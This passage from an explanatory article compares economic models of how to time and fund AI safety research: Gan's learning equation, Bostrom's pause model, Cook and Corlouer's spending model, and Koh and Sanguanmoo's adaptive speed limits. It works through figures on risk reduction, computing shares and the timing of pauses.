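|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% faster | 4.5 times normal |
| 0.5 | 21% faster | 2.7 times normal |
| 0.75 | 10% faster | 1.9 times normal |
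| 1 | No change | Normal |

Gan's example of learning without dedicated computing is what a laboratory finds out by studying models that customers already use. In the equation, this learning doesn't depend on how much customers use the models, even though the example sounds like learning from use. Taking computing away from customers therefore doesn't reduce safety knowledge.

Unlike experience in Wright's law, accumulated knowledge doesn't make later work more productive in Gan's model. If σ is constant, a month of research at the normal share adds as much knowledge late in the period as early in it. At Gan's fitted speed, the danger from a given AI model halves every eight months, and each halving takes the same effort. If danger instead followed a power law in cumulative safety work, as unit cost does under Wright's law, each halving would require multiplying that work by a constant factor.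 Large reductions in danger therefore take much less work under Gan's equation than under a power law.

But its assumption about computing is less optimistic. Learning depends on safety's share of total computing, not on the amount safety uses, and total computing doubles every six months in the scenario. After 18 months, a constant share is eight times as much computing, but learning is no faster. Each unit of knowledge therefore takes more computing over time, whereas on a learning curve it would take less.

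All these numbers are assumptions about one scenario. Gan took the 18-month period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The same example gives a 40 percent chance under stricter safety rules, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause. Gan chooses σ so that the pause lowers the risk by that amount. The values of ψ and α are Gan's own assumptions, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

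### What changes if more learning comes with time?

Gan uses the model to ask whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from capability research delays better AI models but gives safety knowledge more time to grow before they arrive.

Whether taking computing from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers depends on how much computing customers will be able to use once that research is finished and its computing becomes available. If they can use most of it, they lose a lot when the research is delayed, so taking computing from them now causes a smaller loss. In Gan's baseline, taking computing from capability research causes the smaller loss if customers will be able to use less than 63.5 percent of all computing.

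This threshold rises to 75.2 percent when ψ is 0.75 and to 116 percent when ψ is 0.9. Since customers can't use more than 100 percent, slowing capability research is always the cheaper choice at ψ = 0.9. Extra safety computing adds little when most learning comes with time, whereas a delay allows more time for every form of learning. The threshold also rises if returns to safety computing diminish faster. With ψ back at 0.5 and α at 0.2, it is 95 percent.

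A laboratory that believes progress comes with time should therefore buy time, while one that believes it comes from effort has more reason to fund safety research. But the value of customer services matters at least as much as learning. In the baseline, this value grows with the square root of the services provided. The threshold falls to 36.5 percent if value grows in proportion to services, and rises to 240 percent if it grows only with their fourth root.

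In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same learning equation to a regulator who promises to cap the monthly danger and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing goes to safety research, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

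If the cap and the normal speed of learning stay the same, that minimum falls to 10.5 months when ψ is 0 and rises to 47 months when ψ is 1. If all learning came with time, the regulator would have to break one of the two promises, however much computing went to safety. A power law would also make the target far harder to reach. With an exponent of 1, reducing the danger by a factor of 57 would take 57 times the initial total of safety work.

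### Why safety research comes first in Gan's model

Under the baseline assumptions, the best plan front-loads safety research, so safety's computing falls relative to customers' over the 18 months. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the period for extra safety research. Keeping safety at a constant 14.8 percent of computing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A plan that starts with more than a third of all computing in safety, then returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14 percent.

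Early safety research is worth more because it protects every later AI model. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, since there is less computing to give up and the available models aren't yet very good. These reasons for starting early differ from the shadow value of experience, which comes from making later work cheaper.

Gan proves that the ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls if several conditions hold. The limit on what customers give up must bind, services must carry the same weight at every date apart from a small discount, and the danger must end when the period does. Learning must also depend on safety's share of computing, and total computing must grow at a rate at least twice the discount rate. The proof applies only while the laboratory is free to adjust both shares. The ratio can rise if the productivity of safety research grows fast enough,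 which in Gan's scenario means by more than 5.5 percent a month.

The best ratio of safety to customer computing falls over time whatever the value of ψ, but a higher ψ lowers the ratio at every date. Other things equal, the ratio is proportional to (1 − ψ)², so raising ψ from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts it by three-quarters.

The companion paper tests when a single 12-month pause for safety research does the most good. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, the best time is the very beginning, and the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and early knowledge loses half its value along the way, the best time is month 9.2, and the risk falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Each change alone hardly matters. Even if productivity triples, the best time is still the beginning as long as early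 knowledge keeps its value. So Bostrom's case for pausing late depends on either a much larger burst of progress or early knowledge that goes out of date.

### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

Some economists study a different problem, in which nobody knows at first whether a technology is harmful. In a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about the risks as time passes, while in a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, it learns by adopting the technology. According to Gans, learning with time leads to gradual adoption, while learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. A slow rollout reduces exposure to harm without delaying what people learn as time passes, but it does delay what they can learn only from use.

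Suppose an AI product causes an obvious failure once in every 100,000 months of use. A developer with 10,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure in the first month, and one with 100,000 users has about a 63 percent chance. But if the failure appears only after someone has used the product for six months, no number of users will reveal it in the first month, and a fast rollout will expose all the users before the developer has any warning.

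Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down, while a regulator sets the rules. They find that the regulator should use an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, the cap may rise quickly if the first months go well, or stay where it is if a test reveals a serious fault.

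This policy gives the best guaranteed result even when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than choosing the scale directly, and the guarantee is based on this case. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the cap allows, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this can't make the expected outcome worse than the guarantee. They also show that, with a finite number of possible scales, no other policy with the same guarantee would leave the regulator with no reason to abandon it later.

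The policy therefore takes the same form whether the company learns by doing or by waiting, but the regulator has to calculate the level of the cap from what it expects to learn at each scale and date. A regulator that learns mainly from use would generally allow a larger early rollout than one that learns mainly with time. The result also assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and cares relatively more about the technology's benefits than its harms.

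In an extension of the model, the technology can become safe over time, for example through AI safety research. This progress is no faster at larger scales and may be slower. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, though the caps change. Spending plays no role, so the extension is closer to Bostrom's model than to Cook and Corlouer's. People learn about the danger by using the technology, but this use doesn't make the next safety test cheaper.

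### The same decision in each model

The models differ most clearly on what happens if developers stop for a year and spend nothing on safety. The table compares such a year with one in which they double their safety effort, using each model's default settings and the simplest version of Bostrom's model.

| Model | A year's wait with no safety effort | A year of doubled safety effort |
|---|---|---|
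| Bostrom | Risk falls at the usual rate | Risk falls at the usual rate |
| Cook and Corlouer | The research stock shrinks by 3% | Spending adds 23% more research than usual |
| Gan | Danger from a given AI model falls by 40% | Danger falls by 71%, compared with 64% at normal effort |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | People may learn more about the danger | Safety spending is not in the model |

Bostrom's constant rate of progress, like a time trend in prices, makes sense only if somebody keeps doing the research during the wait. He describes progress as the result of further safety work, but his model leaves out the cost of that work and the possibility that it stops. In Cook and Corlouer's model, waiting without research brings only financial returns, which they assume start at 20 percent a year. At that rate, each dollar saved becomes $1.20 after a year, which has the same effect as a 17 percent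 yearly fall in the price of research.

Cheaper safety tools would have a modest effect in these models. If all the safety work that uses computing became half as expensive, the same computing would do twice as much of it, which in Gan's equation is the same as doubling the safety share. Combining Gan's model with Bostrom's gives only a rough illustration of the effect, because danger builds up during development in Gan's model and comes from a single launch in Bostrom's. With Gan's normal rate of learning and a starting risk of 75 percent, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest model is 3.4 years. Halving the cost of the work shortens this wait by about five months if ψ is 0.5, by about nine months if ψ is 0, and not at all if ψ is 1. Under Wright's law with b = 0.5, evaluators would have to quadruple their experience to halve the cost.
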